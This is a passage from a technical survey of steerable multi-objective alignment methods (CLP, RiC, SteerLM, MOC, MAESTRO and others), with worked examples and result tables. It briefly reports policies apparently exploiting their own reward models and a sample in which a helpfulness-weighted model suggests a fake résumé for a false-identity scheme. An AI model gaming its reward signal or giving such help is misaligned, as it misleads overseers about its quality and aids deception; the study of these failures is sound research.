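Most of the experiments used a T5 model with 220 million parameters and XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. There were three rewards. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. An *entailment* model estimates whether the article supports the summary. The third reward comes from a model that scores overall quality and was trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

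The rewards conflict, mostly over length. ROUGE and the quality model tend to give higher scores to longer, more descriptive summaries, while the entailment model gives higher scores to short ones.

Raw scores ran from about −7 to 0 for entailment, 19 to 29 for ROUGE and −1.6 to 2 for quality. Wang and colleagues rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1 so that ROUGE's larger scale would not distort the weights.

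Two baselines separate the effect of CLP's training method from the effect of averaging models. Rewarded Soups stores and averages full models as the full version of CLP does, and differs only in how it trains them. The prompting baseline trains across weight vectors as CLP does, but uses a single model. It receives the weights as text at the start of the prompt, with each number repeated five times so that the model attends to it.

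Every method got 30,000 training steps in total. Rewarded Soups split these evenly among its specialists, so each got 15,000 steps with two rewards and 10,000 with three. A 30,000-step run of the 220-million-parameter model took about eight hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, including evaluations.

With two rewards, the full and attention versions mostly dominated Rewarded Soups, both for entailment against ROUGE and for entailment against quality. The prompting baseline also mostly dominated Rewarded Soups, which suggests that the improvement comes from training across weight vectors. But results from prompting and the final-layer version were bunched in a small part of the front, so changing the reward weights had little effect, while results from the full and attention versions spread much further. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't calculate a hypervolume or a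 span, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with the figures for other methods.

The three-reward experiment tested 13 weight vectors. The full version beat Rewarded Soups at all the intermediate ones, and the attention version was close behind. Rewarded Soups won at the three corners, where one reward has all the weight. This is expected, because at a corner it returns the specialist for that reward.

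The specialists' mixtures probably did worse than CLP because of the mixing, not because each specialist had trained for only a third as long. Even with less training, each specialist beat CLP at the corner where only its own reward counted.

CLP's weakness at the corners may come from how its training sampled the weights. Wang and colleagues drew the weight vectors from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all vectors equally likely. With three rewards, a particular reward has only a 1 percent chance of getting a weight above 0.9. CLP therefore spends about 300 of its 30,000 training steps near each corner, while a specialist spends 10,000 steps exactly on it. Specialists may be better for someone who will mostly want extreme settings.

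Conditional Language Policy also tests distributions that favour the corners, where one reward gets nearly all the weight. With two rewards, a uniform draw gives one of them a weight above 0.9 a fifth of the time. Under the most extreme alternative, a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, this happens more than half the time. The gradient rule suggests such lopsided draws should push the copies further apart. In the experiments, steerability sometimes improved, but the quality of the front fell somewhat.

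### Training time and model size

The two better versions of CLP were steerable after 10,000 steps. The prompting baseline needed 60,000, and the final-layer version was similarly slow. Even after 90,000 steps, prompting remained less steerable than the full version. Combining parameter mixing with reward weights in the prompt helped slightly when trading off entailment and ROUGE, but made little difference when trading off entailment and quality.

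Prompting also depended heavily on the size of the model. In the trade-off between entailment and quality, changing the weights in the prompt had almost no effect with 60 million parameters but produced a much wider range of results with 770 million. CLP's full and attention versions worked at both sizes. Larger models may be better at using numbers in their prompts, in which case part of CLP's advantage would shrink as models grow. Current models are far larger than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

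The largest experiment used a policy with three billion parameters and reward models with 11 billion. Training ran for 6,000 steps on Reddit posts instead of news, with rewards for factuality and summary quality. The full and attention versions again dominated most of the baselines' results and remained steerable, while the final-layer version's results collapsed to a small region.

### What changed in the summaries

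Wang and colleagues print a handful of summaries at three settings, which show what the weights control better than the curves do. One article is about the radio presenter Dave Cash, who played his first record in Canada in 1964 and later joined the pirate station Radio London. With a weight of 0.8 on entailment and 0.2 on ROUGE, the full version produced the summary "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With the weights reversed, the summary named him Kenny Cash, apparently a mix-up with another DJ in the article, and placed his first show on Radio London.

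The first summary avoids both mistakes by leaving out the name and the station. The same thing happened with an article about the Super Bowl's television ratings. The summary at the high entailment setting said only that the game had "attracted a huge audience", while those at the other two settings gave a figure of 120.8 million viewers, which was the peak rather than the average. For this article, the final-layer version and the prompting baseline each produced the same sentence at all three settings.

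A few examples can't establish how often this happens, but a model can become more factual by claiming less. A safety reward might similarly teach a model to write stories that are safe mainly because hardly anything happens in them, and the scores would still show a successful trade-off.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare summaries of 2,000 news articles written by the 770-million-parameter policies. Each method produced one summary with a weight of 0.8 on entailment and another with 0.8 on quality. Gemini judged which method's entailment-weighted summary was more concise and which method's quality-weighted summary was better and more comprehensive. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because language models often favour whichever text comes first. A method won an article if Gemini chose it on both questions, or chose it on one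 and gave inconsistent answers on the other.

| Version of CLP | Lead over prompting | Lead over Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Attention | 16.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Final layer | Roughly level | −3.1 points |

These are differences in win rate, in percentage points. The pair of questions is a reasonable test of steering, because a model that wrote the same summary at both settings could not easily beat its rival on both conciseness and comprehensiveness. However, Gemini judged the high-entailment summaries on conciseness, not on whether they were true, so the result is better evidence of control over length and detail than over factuality.

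It is also odd that the attention version did better than the full version, which has more parameters to adjust and was at least as steerable on the reward curves. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the extra parameters let the full version exploit the reward models more, but the experiments don't test that.

The experiments included no reward for creativity or safety, and they used no human raters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models only approximate how people read a text. They expect other uses of CLP to need human evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They also warn that a model that can adapt to any weighting of its objectives may be more likely to act against social norms.

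### Steering by risk

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CLP's attention and final-layer designs to a different kind of control. The operator chooses how much weight to give the model's worst responses, rather than how to weigh one reward against another. In every method described so far, average scores can hide rare but serious failures, and this control addresses that problem.

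The setting is a *risk level* $q$ between 0 and 1. Training maximizes the average score of the worst fraction $q$ of responses to each prompt, where the score includes the KL penalty. This average is the *conditional value at risk*. At $q=1$ it is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of $q$ make the model more cautious.

Suppose 90% of one policy's responses score 5 and the other 10% score −10, while a second policy's responses always score 3. The first policy has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. At $q=0.5$, the second policy is better, because the worst half of the first policy's responses averages 2. At $q=0.1$, the first policy's average falls to −10, while the second's is still 3.

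Finding the worst responses directly would mean ranking many samples for every prompt. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula instead:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

$Z$ is the score of a random response, and $\eta$ is a threshold that separates the worst responses from the others. For the first policy at $q=0.5$, the best threshold is 5. One response in ten falls short of it by 15, so the average shortfall is 1.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 3, and subtracting that from 5 gives 2, as before. A second network, trained alongside the policy, learns to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level.

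A weight vector can serve directly as the mixing proportions, but a risk level is a single number with a nonlinear effect on the objective. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small network that converts the risk level into proportions for mixing five sets of trainable changes to the starting model. They train at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and test at the values in between. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score at every trained level is within $\varepsilon+2Lh$ of the best possible score at any level between them. Here $h$ is the spacing of the trained levels and $L$ is a constant, so closer spacing gives a better guarantee.

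The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small open model, on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, continuing text without toxicity and avoiding harmful responses. Mixing parameters again worked better than putting the setting in the prompt. But mixing the attention parameters worked only slightly better than mixing the final layer, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a clear gap. Copying the final layer also added more parameters than copying attention (2.03 million compared with 0.74 million) and needed more memory (about 23 gigabytes compared with 15).

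Adding more sets of changes helped only up to a point. On the harmfulness task, going from one set to five raised the score at a risk level of 0.2 from 7.34 to 8.54. Going to 16 sets raised the average score by only another 0.4 percent, and with 32 it was slightly lower than with five.

These are the harmfulness results at the four risk levels that the model had not trained on. Each figure is the average safety score of the worst responses at that level, and higher is safer:

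| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Output mixing of two specialists | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One specialist, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate specialist for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Conditioned policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The conditioned policy comes within 0.04 of a specialist trained for each exact level, and it clearly beats mixing the outputs of the two nearest specialists. Safety ratings from a separate language model, Gemma 4, gave similar results. It rated the exact specialists' responses safer than the conditioned policy's 52.5 to 56.4 percent of the time, but rated the output mixtures' responses safer only 23 to 31 percent of the time.

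The middle row of the table makes the benefit of steering less clear, though. A single specialist trained at the cautious level of 0.1 comes within 0.06 of the conditioned policy at every level, which is less than the variation between training runs. On this task, caution about the worst responses barely reduced performance elsewhere, so there was little trade-off for the operator to control. The trade-off was larger for film reviews. At a risk level of 0.8, the cautious specialist scored 0.79 for positive sentiment and the conditioned policy scored 0.90, although the results varied a lot between runs.

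Liu and colleagues suggest less cautious settings for creative writing, where too much caution could make responses less helpful or less varied. None of their three tasks measures helpfulness or variety, so we can't tell from the experiments what a writer would gain by accepting more risk.

They also don't say how to choose the risk level, and note that other fields have no generally accepted procedure for it either. Because a user could raise the level on purpose to make a model less careful, they recommend that in high-stakes uses such as medicine and law, operators allow only a tested range of settings and log users' choices.

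## Rewards-in-Context: asking for target scores in the prompt

The prompting baseline in the CLP experiments receives its weights as text and learns what they mean through reinforcement learning. Asking for scores directly in the prompt, for example a harmlessness of 2.0 and a helpfulness of 1.5, takes less compute. The model can learn what such a request means by imitating answers that have already been scored.

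*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea to handle several rewards. Its method, RiC, uses only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token.

### Learning from scored answers

RiC begins with an ordinary dataset of prompts and answers. Every reward model scores every answer, and Yang and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. They round the scores to one decimal place, add them to the end of the prompt, and train the language model to reproduce the answer.

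Suppose an answer in the dataset explains how to pick a lock and scores −1.3 for harmlessness and 0.9 for helpfulness. The model receives the question followed by these two numbers and learns to produce that answer. Poor answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what kind of answer gets a low score.

Few answers in the dataset do well on every objective, so in a second stage the model writes more of them:

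1. Pick 20,000 training prompts at random. Request the highest score on every objective except one, and a random score on that one.
2. Have the model answer, and score its answers with the reward models.
3. Discard any answer that doesn't beat the 70th percentile on at least one objective.
4. Retrain the model on the remaining answers, each labelled with the scores it actually received.

The relabelling makes answers that miss their target scores useful for training. If the prompt asked for (4.0, 1.0) and the answer scored (1.8, 0.6), the answer becomes a correct example of (1.8, 0.6). Most of the second stage's improvement came from training on the new answers, and filtering them added only a little.

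### Turning weights into targets

Someone who knows their priorities may have no idea which scores are attainable, so RiC converts a weight vector into targets. With $N$ objectives, the target for objective $i$ is

$$T_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N\\[2pt] r_i^{\min}+N\,w_i\,\big(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}\big) & \text{if } w_i<1/N\end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the ends of that reward's range, which are about −4 and 4 after rescaling. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the harmlessness target is 4. The helpfulness target is −4 + 2 × 0.2 × 8, or −0.8.

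The formula comes from a simplified optimization problem. Let $z_i$ be the target for objective $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best request maximizes $\sum_i w_iz_i$ subject to $\big(\sum_i z_i^p\big)^{1/p}\le 1$, where $p$ sets the assumed shape of the Pareto front. With two objectives and $p=2$, the front is a quarter circle and the solution is $z_i=w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. As $p$ grows, the front approaches a square, on which every score can reach its maximum at once, so the best request is the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. That would leave the operator with no control, so Yang and colleagues lower the target for any objective with a below-average weight.

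The table compares this rule with the quarter-circle rule and with a simple straight line from the lowest score to the highest:

| Weights | RiC's rule | Quarter circle | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (4, 4) | (1.7, 1.7) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (4, −0.8) | (3.8, −2.1) | (2.4, −2.4) |
| (1, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |

In the experiments, the first two rules gave very similar results, and both beat the straight line. This may be because the straight line sets only average targets for both objectives at equal weights, as the first row shows.

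The last row shows a difference from the weighted sum, where a weight of zero means that the objective is ignored. In RiC, a weight of zero requests the lowest possible score. In one sample prompt, a user wants to work as a bank teller under a false identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the reply listed the false documents to obtain, and with equal weights it gave ordinary advice about applying for a job. With all the weight on harmlessness, the reply only repeated that it didn't understand the question. This was harmless but close to the least helpful answer possible, which matched the target. In the same way, an operator who sets the safety weight to zero is asking for an unsafe answer, which is riskier than ignoring safety.

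### Results on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 conversations with an assistant. Three reward models scored harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. On 2,000 test prompts, they compared RiC with Rewarded Soups and with specialist models that they trained with PPO at five fixed weight vectors.

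RiC's front lay outside both rivals' fronts when helpfulness was traded off against harmlessness and against humour. The specialists consistently beat the soups. With all three objectives weighted equally, RiC had the most balanced scores, while models trained on a single reward did well on that reward and poorly on the others. As with CLP, the results appear only as curves, without a hypervolume.

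RiC's advantage was larger on summaries of Reddit posts, where one reward measured faithfulness and the other how much people would like the summary. This comparison was less even, because RiC started from the untuned model, while the specialists and soups started from a version that had gone through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The untuned model already wrote faithful summaries, but fine-tuning made them less faithful, and the specialists and soups had trouble regaining that faithfulness. Yang and colleagues think this explains the gap.

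The savings in training were large:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Five specialists | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| RiC, first stage only | 54 |
| RiC with two rounds of new answers | 153 |

The first stage alone gave a good Pareto front. RiC also worked with models of one and three billion parameters, although larger models generally did better.

Rewards-in-Context failed when the two rewards were too correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and two simple measures of a summary's length and reading difficulty, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. The researchers suggest that the model learned the correlation and followed only one of the two target scores.

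### Three related designs

NVIDIA's *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came a few months earlier and has a creativity setting. It puts seven scores from 0 to 9 in the prompt, for quality, toxicity, humour, creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. Dong and colleagues first train a model to predict these scores from human ratings of 48,800 conversations, then use it to label a larger collection. They train a second model to write each answer given its prompt and scores. The second model then writes new answers at the top quality setting, the first model scores them, and the second trains again on the scored answers. A 43-billion-parameter version earned 104.2 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's total score on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For that test, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else, including creativity, to 0, so it didn't measure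 the effect of raising creativity. Researchers still use SteerLM-style prompts as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, put a score from 1 to 5 in the prompt for each objective the user wants to control. After supervised training on labelled answers, they add a round of DPO that rewards closeness to the request. An answer loses value in proportion to the distance between the requested and actual scores on each controlled objective, and gains its score on each uncontrolled one. Suppose the user requests a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty free, and both objectives count equally. One answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another scores 3 and 4. The first is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 and the second (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so DPO trains the model to prefer the second. Without the request, the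 first would be worth more, at 4 against 3.5.

They tested Mistral-7B on general helpfulness, honesty and resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10:

| Model and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Helpfulness set to 5 | **7.11** | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
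| Honesty set to 5 | 6.22 | **8.66** | 5.27 | **6.71** |
| Harmlessness set to 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | **7.30** | 5.92 |

The settings clearly work, but they have drawbacks. Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69, the highest of any model they tested, but they used the best setting for each test. This is a fair use of a steerable model only if the operator knows in advance which prompts are attacks.

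Directional Preference Alignment, unlike the other designs, puts priorities in the prompt instead of target scores. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) expresses these priorities as a direction, a set of numbers whose squares add up to one. For example, (0.8, −0.6) means more helpfulness and less verbosity. Rescaled to add up to one, these are weights of 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity. For each prompt and direction, the model writes 16 answers, and training keeps only the one with the highest weighted sum. An answer scoring 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets 20 under this direction, and a shorter one scoring 60 and 40 gets 24, so the model learns to imitate the shorter one. After four rounds, the model's front dominated those of SteerLM and a DPO-trained model when scored by the reward model used in training. GPT-4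 Turbo also rated it above SteerLM, but only about level with the DPO model.

### The limits of imitation

All of these methods except Controllable Preference Optimization, with its DPO stage, learn purely by imitation. This makes training simple and stable, and adding another objective to RiC only makes the prompt slightly longer. But a perfect imitator does something different from a policy that maximizes a reward. Suppose RiC's first stage worked perfectly. Given a prompt $x$ and requested scores $r$, the model would then produce an answer $y$ with probability

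$$p(y\mid x,r)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbf{1}\big[R(x,y)=r\big]}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(r\mid x)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ describes the dataset and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for answers with exactly the requested scores and 0 for all others. The best policy under a KL penalty, by contrast, shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. The imitator has no such preference. It reproduces answers with the requested scores, and if no answer has them, the denominator is zero and the data do not determine what it should write.

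Users can easily request a combination of scores that no answer can achieve. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of asking SteerLM for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and almost no length. RiC's prompt contains such a request whenever the weights are equal, because both target scores are then set to 4. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about five of the 160,000 answers would score above 4 on a given objective. If the two scores were also independent, the chance of an answer exceeding 4 on both would be about one in a billion.

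RiC still works at this setting because the model extrapolates. In a test with a single reward, higher requests generally produced higher scores, so a request for 4 acts as an instruction to score as high as possible. But the first stage doesn't check whether the answers reach the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) makes the same criticism of SteerLM, whose training doesn't explicitly enforce the requested scores. It describes a revised version that samples several answers to each request and makes those that match it more likely. RiC's second stage is a weaker remedy because it adds better examples to imitate but never penalizes the model for missing a target.

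The range set for each reward also has to be right, because it determines the target scores in the prompt. If the range goes up to 4 but the reward's real maximum is 1.5, targets above 1.5 can't be reached, and much of the control may have no effect.

### A less favourable comparison

Lee and colleagues retested RiC in 2026 on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. They were proposing a rival method, MAESTRO, which states the weights directly in the prompt and trains by reinforcement learning. Their comparison of RiC with Rewarded Soups is still informative because neither method was theirs. Rewarded Soups had a higher hypervolume than RiC for harmlessness against helpfulness (8.79 to 6.60) and for humour against helpfulness (5.54 to 4.55). RiC was ahead only on summaries (1.32 to 0.92).

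The result for harmlessness and helpfulness reverses the original finding, even though both teams used LLaMA-2-7B, the same two reward models and nearly the same training settings. The difference may come from the data. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training examples, less than a fifth as many as HH-RLHF, and a model that learns by imitation needs examples of many different score combinations.

RiC also lost its compute advantage on the smaller dataset, taking 20.1 GPU hours against 18.5 for the soups. This is probably because a single pass of PPO is much shorter on fewer prompts, while RiC's number of training steps stayed the same. RiC's front also collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with other reward models, which suggests it had learned to imitate answers that its own reward models scored highly.

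## MAESTRO: stating the weights in the prompt and choosing which to train on

Lee and colleagues compared RiC and Rewarded Soups for their own method, MAESTRO, which trains a model by reward and states the model's priorities in a sentence before every question, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The percentages are the weight vector. Choosing them, unlike choosing RiC's target scores, doesn't require knowing which scores a model can reach.

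Stating the weights in the prompt also makes a steerable model efficient to run, because one set of parameters serves every setting, whereas CLP and the soups need a new blend for each one. But it is hard to train the model to act on the stated weights. CLP's prompting baseline learned this slowly, and its results covered only a small part of the front. Later methods have changed both the training signal and the choice of weight vectors to train on.

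### Prompting without training

The simplest option is to skip the training and ask an ordinary instruction-following model for the desired balance. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters. They asked for a level from 0 to 4 of one quality, such as humour, and then for levels of two qualities at once. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs to rank them by each quality. The table gives the correlation between the requested and judged rankings for short stories, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none. When they requested two qualities, they varied the level of the second at random.

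| Model | Humour alone | Humour, with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity, with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

All three models could control humour on its own. Adding a request for persuasiveness reduced Llama's control by more than half but made little difference to Qwen's. Control over clarity fell more, and holding politeness at a fixed level hardly helped, raising Gemma's correlation only to 0.35. Labroo and colleagues had deliberately paired qualities that people can tell apart and might want to set separately.

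Safety was not among the six qualities they tested. Today's leading models are much larger than these three and may handle two requests at once better. But the results give a reason to train a model to follow several settings together, even if it already follows each one alone.

### Learning from pairs of answers

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train a model on comparisons between answers. "Online" means that the current model writes new answers throughout training, so the method doesn't depend on a fixed collection. At each step, they draw a weight vector, round its values to one decimal place and write it before the prompt. The model gives two answers, and reward models score both without seeing the weights. DPO then trains the model to favor the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores.

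Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.46. With a weight of 0.2, the second wins by 0.64 to 0.42. The preference flips at a helpfulness weight of about 0.44, and training on pairs that flip teaches the model to use the weights in the prompt. If one answer is better on both objectives, it wins at every weight, so the pair teaches the model nothing about the trade-off.

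Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on assistant conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The online DPO policy's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a policy with the same weights in its prompts but trained with REINFORCE. It did not completely dominate the front of a soup of two specialists, each trained with online DPO. That soup reached the highest score on each reward but had worse trade-offs between them, because each specialist did poorly on the other's reward.

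Gemini 1.0 Ultra also judged 1,000 answers, and the online DPO policy's win rate was 3 to 15 percent higher than the alternatives'. The lead was smallest over the REINFORCE policy. Training across weight vectors may therefore matter more than the choice between DPO and REINFORCE.

The online DPO policy became more steerable with training. After one pass through the summarization data, it already earned higher rewards than RiC but covered only a narrow range of trade-offs, which widened considerably with further passes. RiC's front was wide early on but then stopped improving.

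In one case, two policies answered the bank-teller question from RiC's examples with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The online DPO policy advised against using a false identity and listed the risks, while the REINFORCE policy suggested a fake résumé with invented qualifications. An operator can tell little about a model's safety from the weights alone and would have to test each model.

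### Penalizing the wrong balance

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a second training signal. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), uses PPO to maximize the weighted sum, but it also penalizes the model when the balance of its scores strays from the weight vector. In slightly simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_kJ_k(\theta)\;-\;c_2\,\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(\bar R_k-w_k\big)^2-\phi\Big)$$

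where $J_k$ is the ordinary PPO objective for reward $k$, $\bar R_k$ is the model's average score on that reward after rescaling, and $\phi=0.1$ is the error allowed before the penalty applies. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ add up to one. The algorithm recalculates them at each step, looking for an update that improves both terms.

The rescaling subtracts the running average from a reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1, so an average answer gets a 1. A weight of 0.8 then corresponds to a score 0.4 standard deviations below average, and a weight of 0.2 to a score 1.6 standard deviations below. An average answer exceeds both of these targets, so this penalty pushes both scores down, and it pushes the score on the less important objective down four times as hard.

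MOC therefore separates the settings partly by performing worse on whatever the user cares less about. As with RiC, a user who sets a low safety weight is to some extent asking for less safe answers.

The penalty did improve control. He and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs of settings whose results come out in the right order, subtracts those in the wrong order and divides by the total number of pairs. There are 55 pairs among eleven weight vectors. They tested each part of the objective on Qwen2.5-7B, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the rewards:

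| Training signal | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 | 27 |

With the penalty alone, the order was no better than chance. Adding the penalty to the weighted sum also raised the hypervolume, possibly because a wider front dominates more area.

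On LLaMA-2-7B, MOC's hypervolume was 14.18 for humour against helpfulness, compared with 6.69 for RiC and 6.10 for Rewarded Soups. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the hypervolumes were much closer, at 10.22, 9.26 and 8.91 respectively. MOC put all eleven settings in the right order on both tasks and did the same with four groups of weight vectors it had not trained on. Control was weaker with three objectives, where MOC's average tau fell to 0.66, still twice RiC's 0.33.

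### Which weight vectors to practise on

MOC trains on a fixed list of eleven weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Most other methods draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each weight vector a probability density proportional to

$$w_1^{\alpha_1-1}\times w_2^{\alpha_2-1}\times\dots\times w_m^{\alpha_m-1}$$

These $\alpha$'s have nothing to do with CLP's KL strength. When they are all equal to 1, the exponents are zero, which gives the uniform draws that CLP used. Values below 1 favour the corners, and values above 1 favour the centre. With two objectives, the differences are large:

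| Value of both α's | Draws with one weight above 0.9 | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Drawing the weights uniformly is a natural default. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a comparison model whose prompt states the weights. It draws the weights once for each training example and reuses them on every pass through the data, so the model never trains on the same example with two different sets of weights.

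If training draws nearly equal weights too often, a model gains little reward by adapting its answers to them. Suppose a model can write only a bold answer that scores (5, 1) or a cautious one that scores (1, 5). If it always writes the same kind, its average reward is 3. If it picks the better kind for each weight vector, its average reward rises to 4 with uniform draws, but only to about 3.5 with $\alpha=5$. The gain is about half as large with $\alpha=5$ because the two answers earn similar rewards on most draws.

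Drawing too often from the corners causes the opposite problem. The model practises the extremes much more than compromises, so it may learn two behaviours and switch between them. Gupta and colleagues saw both failures with the same method. On the assistant conversations, low values of $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, high values produced a policy whose results clustered around a single point on the front. Their best settings were 1.0 for conversations and 0.7 for summaries.

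In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang and colleagues had already found the prompting baseline especially sensitive to this choice. Draws concentrated near the corners helped steering, while draws concentrated at the centre made the model collapse towards one behaviour. This matches what Gupta and colleagues saw with summaries. Lee and colleagues describe the finding as steerability improving when the distribution narrows, where "narrow" means concentrated near the corners.

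It doesn't hold for every pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on assistant conversations with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 5. The value 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed. The base model, algorithm and prompts were the same, so a developer who tuned $\alpha$ on one pair would have chosen badly for the other.

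The result for harmlessness agrees with that of Gupta and colleagues, who used a different model and training method. Perhaps this pair of objectives requires more training on intermediate weights because a model can easily learn to refuse or fully comply, but a reply that is both safe and useful is harder to find.

### Training against the weights served worst

Lee and colleagues use a short lemma to show how training on an average can neglect rare weight vectors. Take two policies and divide the weight vectors into an easy region and a hard one, where the hard region accounts for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the draws. If the first policy scores $\Delta$ higher than the second in the easy region and $\Delta$ lower in the hard region, its average is higher by

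$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta-\varepsilon\Delta=(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$$

Suppose the hard region gets 10 percent of the draws. One policy scores 4.5 in the easy region and 1.5 in the hard one, while the other scores 4 and 2. The first has the higher average, 4.2 against 3.8, so ordinary training selects it even though it does worse in the hard region. The first policy has the higher average whenever the hard region gets less than half the draws.

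MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution of weight vectors during training. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_w$ is the policy's average weighted reward at $w$. The inner minimization is the *adversary*, an algorithm that moves the distribution towards weight vectors on which the policy scores badly. Each round of training has three parts:

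1. Draw eight prompts and eight weight vectors from the current Dirichlet distribution, and score the policy's answers.
2. Change the $\alpha$'s to make weight vectors with low scores more likely.
3. Draw 64 more prompts with weight vectors from the new distribution, and update the policy with PPO.

The change in the second part is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(R_j-b\big)\Big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}\big[\log w_i\big]\Big)$$

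where $R_j$ is the weighted score of answer $j$, $b$ is the average score in the batch, and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight that answer $j$'s vector gives to objective $i$. The last bracket shows whether that weight was higher or lower than usual. If low scores tend to go with high weights on objective $i$, $g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ rises.

In a small example, the draws start uniform and a batch contains two weight vectors, (0.9, 0.1) with a score of 0.3 and (0.1, 0.9) with a score of 0.7. Then $g_1$ is −0.22 and $g_2$ is 0.22. With $\eta=0.1$, the setting Lee and colleagues use for two objectives, $\alpha$ changes from (1, 1) to (1.022, 0.978). The first objective's average weight rises from 50 to about 51 percent, so the distribution moves slowly unless many batches shift $\alpha$ in the same direction. If balanced vectors get the lowest scores, both components of $\alpha$ rise and the draws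 concentrate around equal weights.

Lee and colleagues cap each $\alpha$ at 100, which prevents the adversary from putting all the draws on the single worst weight vector. Without a cap, training could improve the model at one weight vector while neglecting nearby ones, then jump abruptly to the next.

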